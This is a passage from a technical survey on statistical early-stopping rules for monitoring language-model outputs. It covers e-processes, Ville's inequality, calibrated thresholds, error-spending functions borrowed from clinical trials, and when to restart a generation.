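Among good outputs, then, the ratio is a martingale that starts at 1. It is also the standard example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when one stops. An e-process is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, at fair or unfavourable odds, that the output will end badly. If the output is good, the gambler is unlikely to reach twenty dollars.

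Jean Ville published the inequality that makes this precise in 1939:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α, for a good output) ≤ α.

To prove the 5% bound, suppose the overseer stops when the ratio first reaches 20, or at the end of the output if it never does. Across good outputs, the average ratio at the stop is at most 1. If a share q of good outputs reached 20, they would contribute at least 20q to that average, and the others would contribute at least zero. So 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%. For a single check, this argument is Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents Ville's inequality as the version that holds for all times simultaneously.

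Every sequential test that limits the probability of a false rejection to α amounts to comparing some e-process with 1/α. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*, recall this earlier result and point out its weakness. The e-process can be one that stays at zero until the test rejects and then jumps to 1/α, which gives no information about how close the test is to rejecting. They show how to combine tests at many levels of α into an e-process that grows at the best possible long-run rate if the tests are asymptotically optimal in a suitable sense.

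Ville's inequality allows for outputs of any length, so it is often too cautious for short ones. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, work out exactly where the caution comes from. For a likelihood ratio and a threshold b,

1 = b × (share of good outputs that reach b) + overshoot + remainder.

The overshoot is the average amount by which the ratio exceeds b when it crosses, counting zero for outputs that never cross. The remainder is the average final ratio, counting zero for outputs that crossed. In the ten-step example with a threshold of 20, the three terms are 0.21, 0.07 and 0.72. The first is small because only about 1% of good outputs reach 20. De la Peña and colleagues prove that the remainder equals the share of bad outputs that the test misses, which is 72% here.

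If no output has more than ten steps, the threshold can be much lower. At 7.5, the test rejects 4.5% of good outputs and 48% of bad ones, compared with 1% and 28% at 20. It now rejects an output after two flags at the start or three in the first eight steps. De la Peña and colleagues give an example of a test that distinguishes a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. With at most 150 tosses, lowering the threshold from 20 to 13.15 raises the power from 64% to 71% and keeps false rejections under 5%. They warn that the lower threshold loses its guarantee if the test continues past the planned limit. For a language model, an overseer could use the maximum output length as the limit, but most outputs end well before it.

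Fischer and Ramdas remove some of the waste without fixing a maximum length. They cap the ratio at 1/α, which changes no decision, and then increase each step's multiplier until the average is 1 again. The new test never stops later than the original, but it requires the exact distribution of each multiplier under the null.

Ville's inequality does not protect against an incorrect likelihood ratio. If good outputs actually draw flags on 15% of their steps, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 7/9 = 1.11. The supposed evidence against a good output then grows by an average of 11% per step, so the process is no longer an e-process.

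### Deciding how many answers to sample

Wald's test suits finished answers to the same prompt better than successive steps, because the model samples each answer independently from the same distribution. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the test to decide when to stop collecting answers for a majority vote. The null hypothesis is that the two most frequent answers are equally likely. With this method, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting got 96.7% of the problems right on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A vote of 40 answers had the same accuracy, but the method used 84.5% fewer tokens.

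Wald's guarantee contributes little to the saving. Lee and colleagues set β very high, at about 1 − α, so that sampling ends quickly when no answer dominates. Both of Wald's boundaries are then close to 1, as is the limit on the false rejection rate, α/(1 − β). The method works because o3-mini usually gives one answer far more often than any other.

Singh and Chowdhury also point out that the leading answer can change during sampling, so the hypothesis depends on the same data used to test it. They therefore run a separate e-process for every answer that appears and divide alpha among them, with half for the first answer, a sixth for the second, a twelfth for the third and so on. These shares never add up to more than 1, however many answers the model gives. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, their method was 8.2 percentage points more accurate than best-of-N on MATH-500 and used a 61.7%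 smaller budget.

### Likelihood ratios as prefix values

An overseer with a threshold on the likelihood ratio and one with a threshold on prefix value are applying the same rule in different units. Let p be the model's overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a bad ending given the evidence are the odds at the start multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

(1 − V)/V = likelihood ratio × (1 − p)/p.

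If 60% of outputs are good, the odds of a bad ending start at 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3. At V = 0.1 they are 9 to 1, so the evidence has multiplied them by 13.5. By Ville's inequality, at most 1/13.5 = 7.4% of good outputs ever reach a factor that large. The bound on lost outputs gave the same limit.

The table adds the success rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 (90%) and Mistral-7B-Instruct (26%) on MATH.

| Success rate | Ratio at V = 0.1 | Maximum false rejection rate at V = 0.1 | V at a ratio of 20 |
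|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 1.2% | 0.31 |
| 60% | 13.5 | 7.4% | 0.07 |
| 26% | 3.2 | 32% | 0.017 |

The last column shows that, with alpha fixed at 5%, the overseer abandons the strong model's outputs when they still have a 31% chance of success, but continues the weak model's until their chance is below 2%. Whether either cutoff is sensible depends on the resources a new attempt takes, which alpha doesn't reflect.

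The conversion is exact only if V and the ratio are computed from the same evidence. A ratio computed from scores converts to the average value of all prefixes with the same scores, and some of those prefixes may be much better than others.

Sadhuka and colleagues use an example to show why a low score can be weak evidence. A verifier gives 99% of outputs a score of 0.005 and the remaining 1% a score of 0.5, and both scores match the true success rates. An overseer who wants to lose at most 1% of good outputs might reject everything that scores below 0.01, but this rule rejects about half of the good outputs. Only about 1% of all outputs are good to begin with, so a score of 0.005 merely halves the odds of success, which is a likelihood ratio of 2 against success.

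### E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues turned this theory into a working method, e-valuator, which they released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. Their hypotheses describe whole sequences of scores, as above, and they make no assumption that the scores are independent. They use Bayes' rule in the opposite direction to obtain the likelihood ratio. At each step t, a simple classifier (logistic regression) takes all the scores so far and estimates the probability g that the output will end well. The estimated ratio is

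(1 − g)/g × p/(1 − p).

Each step has its own classifier, trained only on outputs that got at least that far, while p comes from outputs of every length. So being still unfinished at a given step also counts as evidence in the ratio. If failing outputs tend to be longer, the ratio tends to rise with length even when the scores stay the same.

Sadhuka and colleagues train the classifiers on half of the calibration set. They use the other half to set the rejection threshold from the highest ratio that each good output reaches, much as *StopLoss* does with its scores. They do not use 1/α as the threshold because the ratio is only an estimate.

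The experiments tested the method on six benchmarks. Aviary and OctoTools are agents, meaning language models that can call tools such as a search engine. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which wrote a probability of success after each tool call, or an existing process reward model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

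| Benchmark | Generating system | Verifier | AUC | False rejections within alpha when rejecting at 1/α? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical questions) | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.70 | Yes |
| MATH (competition problems) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process reward model | 0.69 | No |
| HotpotQA (general questions) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.65 | No |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process reward model | 0.62 | No |
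| GSM8k (school arithmetic) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.60 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process reward model | 0.59 | No |

The last column shows the result for a variant of Ville's rule that rejects at 1/α until the final step, then uses a lower, random threshold. This variant would keep the false rejection rate within α if the likelihood ratios were exact, but with estimated ratios it exceeded α on four of the six benchmarks, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to estimation error. E-valuator stayed within α on all six, so in practice its guarantee comes from the calibration set rather than Ville's inequality, and the likelihood ratio contributes power.

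Sadhuka and colleagues compared e-valuator with this variant and three other rules. One rejects when the raw score falls below alpha, and another does the same after recalibrating the scores. The last applies e-valuator's way of choosing a threshold to the raw scores. On HotpotQA with alpha at 0.4, four of the five rules gave these results:

| Rule | False rejection rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
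| Variant of Ville's rule | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |

E-valuator catches nearly as many bad runs as the raw score and rejects about half as many good ones. The comparison with the last rule is less clear, because that rule rejected only 12% of good runs when 40% was permitted, possibly because Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote its probabilities as round numbers, so many runs tied for the lowest score and no threshold could separate them. An alpha of 0.4 is also very permissive, since few operators would want to lose three in ten good outputs.

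An overseer saves tokens only if it catches bad outputs early. On MATH with alpha at 0.3, e-valuator took 5.5 steps on average to catch a bad solution, while every other rule took at least 6.8. In one comparison, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the original accuracy, with the share of problems solved falling from 57% to 49%.

That result is only slightly better than skipping problems at random. Randomly skipping 16% of the problems would also use about 84% of the tokens and would keep about 84% of the accuracy, or 48% of problems solved. E-valuator solved about one more problem in a hundred. The raw, recalibrated and threshold-only rules did worse than random skipping, since they needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy. E-valuator showed a clearer gain on its best benchmark, where it kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

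The gain on MATH is small partly because abandoning a bad solution at step six saves only the steps after it, while rejecting a good one loses a correct answer. Sadhuka and colleagues also did not use the saved tokens for new attempts, so accuracy could only fall.

Many of the rejections on MATH came after the first step. Sadhuka and colleagues take this as a sign that the first step strongly affects success. But a first step often does little more than set up the problem, so a low score there may mean that the problem is hard. In that case, the overseer is partly screening out hard problems, and a fresh attempt at the same problem would probably fail too.

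The false rejection rate can hide this because it averages over all problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. Then a quarter of the good solutions are to hard problems. If an overseer rejected 20% of those and none of the good solutions to easy problems, its overall false rejection rate would still be 5%.

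## Sharing out the permitted errors over several checks

A false rejection rate is an average over checkpoints as well as over problems. An overseer that may reject 5% of good outputs could make all of those mistakes at the first check, make all of them at the last, or spread them out. Medical statisticians have studied this choice since the 1970s. In a group sequential trial, the planners set a maximum number of patients and a few points at which to look at the accumulated results. At each look, the statistician stops the trial if a test statistic exceeds that look's cutoff. The planners choose the cutoffs so that, if the drug has no effect, the statistic has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding one.

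Many sets of cutoffs meet this condition. According to *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021), Pocock proposed in 1977 using the same cutoff at every look. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed cutoffs that fall as the data accumulate, so that with four equally spaced looks the first is twice the last. Lan and DeMets extended the idea in 1983 with a method in which the planners first decide how much of alpha the trial may have used by each point, then work out the cutoffs.

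### How a spending function sets the cutoffs

The error-spending function α(t) is the total chance of a false rejection by the time the trial has gathered a fraction t of its planned information. It starts at 0 and ends at alpha. *Bayesian response adaptive randomization design with a composite endpoint* (2022) gives the formulas for the two best-known types:

O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t),

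Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, e is 2.718, and z is 1.96 when alpha is 0.05. Applied to text, with good outputs in place of ineffective drugs, the formulas give these allowances:

| Information so far | O'Brien-Fleming type, total spent | New rejections per 10,000 good outputs | Pocock type, total spent | New rejections per 10,000 good outputs |
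|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.018 | 179 |
| 50% | 0.006 | 55 | 0.031 | 131 |
| 75% | 0.024 | 180 | 0.041 | 104 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 264 | 0.05 | 86 |

The statistician finds the cutoffs one at a time. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the test statistics at the first two looks, in standard errors, and c₁ and c₂ their cutoffs. If the drug has no effect, the cutoffs must satisfy

P(Z₁ ≥ c₁) = α(t₁),

P(Z₁ < c₁ and Z₂ ≥ c₂) = α(t₂) − α(t₁).

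The second equation counts only trials that are still running, because no further error can occur in a trial that has stopped. Solving it requires the joint distribution of Z₁ and Z₂, which are correlated because Z₂ includes all the patients in Z₁. When each statistic adds up results from many independent patients, the two are approximately jointly normal with correlation √(t₁/t₂), or 0.71 between looks at 25% and 50%. A computer can then solve for each cutoff in turn.

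For a test in one direction, the O'Brien-Fleming type gives cutoffs of about 3.75, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.7 standard errors. The Pocock type gives cutoffs between 2.0 and 2.1 at every look. A trial with no early looks would need 1.64, so the O'Brien-Fleming type barely raises the final cutoff, while the Pocock type raises it noticeably but gives a realistic chance of stopping early.

### Whether to spend early or late

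*Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) describes the O'Brien-Fleming type as the most common choice for trials with a single endpoint. Early in a trial, there is little data for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, so the trial should stop then only if the observed effect is large. For the same reason, this type suits text whose early scores are weak.

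Suppose scores are normally distributed, and bad outputs score lower than good ones on average by 0.25 standard deviations at the first of four checks and by 0.75, 1.5 and 2 at the others. The table shows what the overseer gains from a single check that rejects 1.8% of good outputs, the Pocock allowance for the first check.

| Text written at the check | Bad outputs caught | Share of bad outputs' tokens saved |
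|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 9% | 4.4% |
| 75% | 27% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 46% | none |

The first check would save the most tokens per bad output caught, but it catches so few that the third saves nearly three times as many tokens overall. A check on the finished text saves no tokens, but it can still keep a bad output from reaching the reader. The O'Brien-Fleming type leaves more than half of its error allowance for that final check. If something else already checks the finished answers, the overseer would do better to use up the allowance by the last check that still saves tokens.

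Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, reach the opposite conclusion for clinical trials. They computed the cutoffs that stop the trial of an effective drug after the fewest patients on average. With three looks at the data, the best cutoffs use 0.0449 of the permitted 0.05 error probability at the first look. They stopped the trial after an average of 38 patients out of a maximum of 100, compared with 40 for Pocock-type cutoffs and 50 for O'Brien-Fleming-type cutoffs. But every patient in this simulation provides equally strong evidence, so an effective drug has about an 88% chance of passing the first cutoff. Using most of the permitted error early makes sense for text only if the early steps are similarly informative. This may sometimes hold, since many of e-valuator's rejections on MATH came right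 after the first step.

### Spending on missed failures

A spending function can also divide the permitted missed failures among the checks. *Improving Precision through Adjustment for Prognostic Variables in Group Sequential Trial Designs* (2019) describes a design with a spending function for each type of error. Applied to text, the overseer rejects an output if the evidence of failure is above an upper cutoff and accepts it if the evidence is below a lower one. The lower cutoff at each check lets the overseer wrongly accept a set share of bad outputs. With β at 0.10 and equal spending over four checks, that share is 2.5% at each check. Spending more of β at later checks again makes sense if early scores are weak, because an output accepted after step three could still fail in step four.

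The two cutoffs must meet at the final check so that no output remains undecided. This is possible only if the total information is large enough for the chosen α and β. Trial planners can recruit enough patients to ensure this, but an overseer can't lengthen a solution to get more evidence. The weak checker in the ten-step example caught only 48% of bad outputs while rejecting 4.5% of good ones, so no spending function could bring its missed failures down to 10% at a similar false rejection rate. The overseer can limit one error rate, but then has to accept whatever rate results for the other.

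### What counts as information in a text

No published work appears to apply a Lan-DeMets spending function to unfinished text, so using one there means extrapolating from clinical trials. The main difficulty is deciding what t means.

In a trial that compares average outcomes, half the patients provide half the information. But *Sequential nonparametrics and semiparametrics* (2008) describes medical trials with a fixed end date, where the variance of the test statistic does not grow in proportion to the number of patients. The statistician therefore measures progress by the share of the final variance accumulated so far.

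Prefix value suggests a similar measure for text. Across outputs to a prompt with success rate p, the variance of V starts at 0 and ends at p(1 − p). Because V is a martingale, this variance never falls from one checkpoint to the next, so

t = variance of V at the checkpoint / (p(1 − p))

rises from 0 to 1. Suppose p is 0.6, and after step three of ten half the outputs have V = 0.7 and half have V = 0.5. The variance is 0.01, compared with 0.24 at the end. The model has written 30% of the steps but settled only 4% of the outcome. If the overseer counted steps, the Pocock type would let it reject 2.1% of good outputs by then. With t at 4%, the allowance is 0.3%.

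A spending function allows any number of looks, but *YEAST* (2024) notes that it requires a maximum amount of information fixed in advance, when an output's final length is still unknown. An overseer that measured progress in tokens could use the model's token limit as the maximum. A good output that ended at 40% of the limit would then have faced only a 0.2% chance of rejection under the O'Brien-Fleming type, leaving nearly all of the 5% allowance unspent. If the overseer used a typical length instead, it would spend the allowance sooner but could not reject a longer output once it passed that length.

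Verifier scores are also not sums of independent results. A process reward model may give 0.9 to one prefix and 0.3 to the next, and the correlation between the two scores need not equal √(t₁/t₂). With enough finished outputs, the overseer can avoid assuming any distribution. For the O'Brien-Fleming type, the overseer would take 10,000 good outputs, set the first cutoff to reject one of them, set the second to reject 55 of the remaining 9,999, and so on. The method of Ham and colleagues also works from sampled sequences of scores, which finished outputs could in principle supply.

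However, this makes the first cutoff depend on a single output in 10,000. An operator with only a few hundred good outputs would have to skip that check. *Sequential nonparametrics and semiparametrics* also suggests that when most of the error is left for the end, elaborate spending rules add little over the simpler Haybittle-Peto approach from clinical trials, which uses one very strict cutoff at every early look.

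Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, come closest to sharing out error over an unfinished text. Their null hypothesis is that the user's question is answerable, which is already true or false before the model starts writing. Every 250 tokens, the system counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" and stops the model if they appear much more often than they do for answerable questions. For m checks, each gets an equal significance level of

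1 − (1 − α)^(1/m),

which is 0.51% for ten checks at 5%. This formula, the Šidák correction, is exact for independent checks. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are dependent and that nobody knows the maximum length in advance, so they use the median length of the calibration outputs. The rule nevertheless worked reasonably well on GSM-MC, a set of school mathematics questions. Averaged over twelve reasoning models, it stopped 3.75% of the answers to answerable questions and 70% of the answers to questions with missing information.

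### Calibrating on each output's worst score

E-valuator and *StopLoss* limit the total error more simply, by calibrating one threshold on the worst score that each good output receives at any checkpoint, which is the lowest score if the verifier gives low scores to bad text. An output triggers the rule at some checkpoint exactly when its worst score is below the threshold, so the method needs no separate correction for the number of checks or the dependence between them.

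With 99 good calibration outputs and alpha at 5%, the operator can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest worst score, so that four of the 99 fall below it. Now a new good output arrives. If it is exchangeable with the others, meaning that shuffling all 100 would not change their joint probability, its worst score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The overseer rejects it only if it ranks among the five lowest, which has a 5% chance. This argument is the basis of conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from ranks. Schirmer and colleagues use a version called conformal risk control, which chooses the highest threshold for which

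(n/(n + 1)) × (share of good calibration outputs rejected) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With a calibration set of 99 good outputs, there is a 44% chance that the set happens to contain unusually low scores, so that the threshold rejects more than 5% of future good outputs.

High-probability risk control guards against this by limiting the chance of an unlucky calibration set to a second number, delta. If the actual false rejection rate were above 5%, the chance of seeing at most one rejection among 99 good outputs would be below 3.9%. With delta set to 5%, an operator can therefore allow one rejection in the calibration set but not two, because the chance of seeing at most two could be as high as 12%. The resulting threshold rejects 2% of good outputs on average instead of 5%, so the test loses some power.

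The smallest usable calibration set follows from the case of no rejections. If the true rate were above α, n good outputs would all pass with probability less than (1 − α)ⁿ. This must be no more than delta, so

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

When α and δ are both 0.05, the minimum is 59 good outputs, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485. At the success rates that Schirmer and colleagues found on MATH, collecting 59 good solutions would take about 66 attempts with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 227 with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Sadhuka and colleagues split an overall limit of 5% into α = 0.045 and δ = 0.005, which raises the minimum to 116. With fewer than 116 good outputs, their procedure sets an infinite threshold and rejects nothing.

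These outputs must be independent. If the operator samples ten solutions to each of six problems, the 60 solutions may contain little more information than six. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a test of AI agents that provided only 23 independent calibration cases without a failure, too few to support even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitoring policy abstained. With δ at 0.05, a 10% limit requires 29 such cases.

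The operator can limit missed failures in the same way by using the worst scores of bad outputs. Schirmer and colleagues choose the lowest threshold at which no more than the permitted share of bad outputs are missed. That threshold determines the false rejection rate, which they found was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A stronger model also produces fewer bad outputs, so collecting 59 of them would take about 590 attempts with Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 80 with Mistral.

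### Where a single threshold spends its errors

If every check uses the same threshold, the permitted false rejections fall mostly at the steps where good outputs score low. If a verifier gives low scores to opening steps that restate the problem, most false rejections may happen at step one, when the scores are least predictive of the outcome. As with uncorrected checks, good long solutions may also be rejected more often than good short ones.

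Schirmer and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for each step as future work. One way to set them would be to combine a calibrated threshold with a spending rule. The operator would first convert each score into its rank among good outputs at the same checkpoint, so that a score in the lowest 1% becomes 0.01. The operator would then divide this rank by the checkpoint's planned share of the error, so that a low score counts less toward rejection at checkpoints where few rejections are wanted. Finally, the operator would take each output's smallest result across the checkpoints and calibrate a single threshold for it on a fresh set of good outputs. The guarantee on the total error rate would hold even if the shares at individual checkpoints differed slightly from the plan.

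### When new outputs differ from the calibration set

The guarantee no longer holds if new outputs are not exchangeable with the calibration set, and Xie and colleagues tested how far error rates can then miss their target. They calibrated several stopping rules on school arithmetic with a target error rate of 5%, then applied them to other mathematics questions. A rule that stopped unusually long answers rejected 0.6% of the answers to answerable questions on UMWP, where answers tend to be shorter, and 20.7% on MiP, where they tend to be longer. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, wrongly stopped about 40% of Qwen3-14B's answers on MiP and MMLU. A rule that counted uncertainty phrases was much more stable. When calibrated on each output's worst score, it rejected between 2.6% and 5.5% on the four test sets, so the choice of score may matter as much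 as the statistical method.

Thresholds can also become too conservative. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained linear probes to predict when three small open models would fall into endless repetition. With false alarms limited to 5%, the probes wrongly flagged 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy responses to new prompts from familiar sources. On two unfamiliar sources, competitive programming and medical reasoning, they flagged less than 1% of healthy responses. On those two sources, the probes that read Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's and Mistral-7B-Instruct's own activations still caught nearly all the loops, but mostly after the repetition had begun.

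### A single threshold against e-valuator

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues tested whether e-valuator's likelihood ratios add much to a calibrated threshold on the raw score. They compared conformal risk control and high-probability risk control with two versions of e-valuator, one that rejects at 1/α and one that rejects at a calibrated threshold.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, scored each step, and OpenAI's o3-mini compared the final answers with the correct ones. The other two datasets concerned harm. Anthropic Red Teaming contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, and Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored each turn. FineHarm contains single replies, and a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on FineHarm scored each token.

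Every method kept false rejections within the limit except e-valuator at 1/α, which exceeded it on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5% or 10%. On MATH, high-probability risk control and the calibrated e-valuator had similar power. The calibrated e-valuator caught the most failures on Anthropic Red Teaming, while the two single-threshold methods caught the most on FineHarm. The verifier mattered more than the choice among these methods. Power was close to 1 on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for the task, but stayed below 0.8 on Anthropic Red Teaming.

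Schirmer and colleagues saw the same pattern with Mistral's own token probabilities, which detected only about half of the wrong solutions at a 30% limit on false rejections. They scored each step by its least probable token, which worked best of the summaries they tried. All four methods had substantially less power with these scores than with the process reward model's, so e-valuator's more elaborate statistics did not make up for the weaker signal.

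### Which method flags failures earlier

On all three datasets, the single thresholds flagged failures earlier than e-valuator, and on MATH they did so about halfway through the solution. Sadhuka and colleagues, however, found that e-valuator was faster. One of the rules they compared it with, a raw score with a calibrated threshold, is almost the same as the high-probability method of Schirmer and colleagues. On HotpotQA with alpha at 0.4, that rule took 4.3 steps on average to reject a bad run, while e-valuator took 3.2.

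The two papers measure delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues divide the step of the alarm by the output's length, and average only over bad outputs that the method flagged. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average number of steps to reject a bad run, but don't say how they count a run that the method never rejects. If they count it at its full length, a method that misses many failures will look slow.

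Suppose 100 bad outputs have ten steps each. A cautious method catches 36 of them, at step three on average, and a more powerful one catches 78, at step five on average. (The catch rates are those of the two rules on HotpotQA, but the step numbers are invented.) The cautious method is faster if we average only over the outputs each method catches. Counting every missed failure as ten steps reverses the order, with averages of 7.5 steps for the cautious method and 6.1 for the powerful one. The second average is the relevant one for computation, because a missed failure runs to the end. The first can even make a method look worse for catching an additional failure at step nine, although that saves a step.

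This could reconcile the two findings, particularly since Schirmer and colleagues note that e-valuator caught more of the wrong solutions on MATH but caught them later. Other differences between the papers may also contribute. They used different generating models and process reward models, and one counts steps while the other uses shares of the total length. A stronger verifier may also reduce what e-valuator gains from the history of scores. A direct comparison would hold the false rejection rate equal and report the average number of tokens written per bad output, counting missed failures at full length.

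De Negri and colleagues recommend reading any timing figure together with the share of failures caught. They also show that catching failures is not enough. A rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches its 4,096-token limit caught every repetition loop in all three models, with false alarms on at most 0.2% of healthy responses, but saved no tokens. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe that reads the model's activations usually raised its first alarm about 100 tokens after the loop began. That was too late to count as a warning, but the typical loop ran for nearly 3,700 tokens, so stopping at the alarm would still have avoided most of it.

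## When finishing costs more than starting again

An overseer that stops a bad output early saves tokens, but it must then use tokens to generate a replacement. Neither the test's false rejection rate nor its power measures this tradeoff.

Suppose every output takes 1,000 tokens and 40% succeed. An overseer who keeps sampling until an output succeeds needs 2.5 attempts on average, or 2,500 tokens. Suppose a check can flag half of the outputs partway through, and that flagged outputs succeed 10% of the time if finished and the others 70%. If the overseer abandons flagged outputs at token 200, half of the attempts take 200 tokens and half take 1,000, for an average of 600. Only unflagged outputs can now succeed, so 35% of all attempts do, and each success takes 600/0.35, or about 1,714 tokens. If the same check comes at token 800, each success takes about 2,571 tokens, which is more than with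 no check.

| Flagged outputs stop at token | Average tokens per attempt | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | 1,714 |
| 400 | 700 | 2,000 |
| 600 | 800 | 2,286 |
| 750 | 875 | 2,500 |
| 800 | 900 | 2,571 |
| Never | 1,000 | 2,500 |

All five checks have a false rejection rate of 12.5% and a power of 75%, but the earliest saves 31% of the tokens and the latest uses 3% more. Late in an output, finishing even a poor prefix can take fewer tokens per success than starting again. At token 800, a flagged output needs 200 more tokens and has a 10% chance of success, so finishing takes 2,000 tokens per success, compared with 2,500 for a fresh attempt.

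### Working backwards from the end

Optimal stopping theory deals with decisions like this one, in which someone watches a process unfold and picks the moment to stop that gives the highest expected payoff. Qi (2025), in *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks*, sets out the standard solution as a way to decide how many layers a network should apply to an input. The calculation starts at the last possible step, where the only choice is to take the payoff on offer. One step earlier, the position is worth either the payoff from stopping there or the average value of the next position, whichever is larger. Repeating this back to the start gives

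Uₜ = max(payoff from stopping at t, E[Uₜ₊₁ given everything seen by t]).

The sequence U, called the Snell envelope, gives the expected payoff at each step if every decision from then on is optimal. The best rule stops the first time U is no higher than the payoff from stopping.

For text, let a good output be worth R, let each token cost c, and let W be the value of starting afresh. At each checkpoint the overseer can restart, which is worth W, or pay for the text up to the next checkpoint:

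Uₜ = max(W, E[Uₜ₊₁ given the prefix at t] − c × tokens to the next checkpoint).

When the output is complete, U equals R if the output is good. If it is bad, U equals W, because the overseer can try again. The formula omits the tokens already written, since no decision can recover them.

W, the value of restarting, is also the value at the prompt, so the correct W is the one the calculation returns. For the check at token 200, suppose a good output is worth 10,000 tokens. Then W is 10,000 − 1,714 = 8,286. Finishing a flagged output is worth 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 8,286 − 800 = 7,657, which is less than W, so the overseer should restart. Finishing an unflagged output is worth 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 8,286 − 800 = 8,686, which is more than W, so the overseer should continue. Averaging 8,286 and 8,686 and subtracting the first 200 tokens gives 8,286, which matches W.

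### The restart rule

Let G be the number of tokens that a success costs when the overseer starts afresh and uses the best available rule. Then W = R − cG. If the overseer finishes a prefix with value V and an expected m tokens left, the result is worth

V × R + (1 − V) × W − cm = W + c(VG − m).

This is more than W only if VG is more than m, which means

V/m > 1/G.

The overseer should finish an output only if its chance of success per remaining token exceeds the rate for a fresh attempt. R and c don't affect this comparison; they matter only for whether the task is worth attempting, which requires R to exceed cG.

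Under this rule, the cutoff on V falls as the text grows. With the check at token 200, G is 1,714, so an output with 800 tokens left is worth finishing only if V is above 47%. When G is 2,500, the cutoff is 8% with 200 tokens left and 2% with 50 left. A fixed cutoff such as 10% therefore keeps too many outputs early on and abandons too many near the end.

The formula assumes that an overseer who continues will let the output run to the end. If there will be another check soon, waiting for it can save tokens. Suppose a prefix with 800 tokens left has V = 0.1, but the next 50 tokens will settle the outcome, raising V to 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise lowering it to 0. Writing those 50 tokens and finishing only if V rises to 1 takes 50 + 0.1 × 750 = 125 tokens on average, for a 10% chance of success. That is 1,250 tokens per success, compared with 1,714 for a fresh attempt and 8,000 for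 finishing regardless. The full rule is to continue if any plan for the rest of the output beats 1/G.

### When a restart does not help

All of this assumes that someone can recognise success at the end, for instance by running a program's tests or checking a proof. Otherwise, the overseer has to deliver an output that may be wrong. If it delivers the first output that the check doesn't flag, 70% of its deliveries are good, compared with 40% if it delivers its first attempt. The late check, at token 800, wasted tokens when success was recognisable, but here it improves accuracy and increases the average tokens per delivery from 1,000 to 1,800.

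The other assumption is that a fresh attempt starts with the average chance of success. Suppose instead that half of the problems are easy and succeed on 70% of attempts, half are hard and succeed on 10%, and the check only detects hard problems. The overall numbers are the same as before. But the check now flags every attempt at a hard problem at token 200, so an overseer that restarts after every flag will never finish an attempt. G therefore has to be specific to the current problem, and a low V justifies a restart only if V was higher at the prompt or the remaining text is unusually long.

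Restarting also changes which outputs get through, because valid solutions in a style that the check tends to flag become rarer.

### Weitzman's boxes

An overseer with several unfinished attempts, or a choice of models, has more options than the two in the restart rule, which are to continue or start again. In the late 1970s the economist Martin Weitzman solved a problem of this kind, known as Pandora's box. Someone faces several closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and a known distribution of prizes. They can open as many as they like, in any order, but keep only one prize.

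*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which a person has already found a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes for 1 each. The safer box contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. The riskier box contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Opening only the safer box gains 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 on average, and opening only the riskier one gains 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6. But it's better to open the riskier box first, then the safer one if the riskier one is empty. That plan is worth 11.4 on average after the cost of opening boxes, and the reverse order is worth 11.3. Comparing the boxes one step ahead gives the wrong order because it ignores what the person can still do if the first box is empty.

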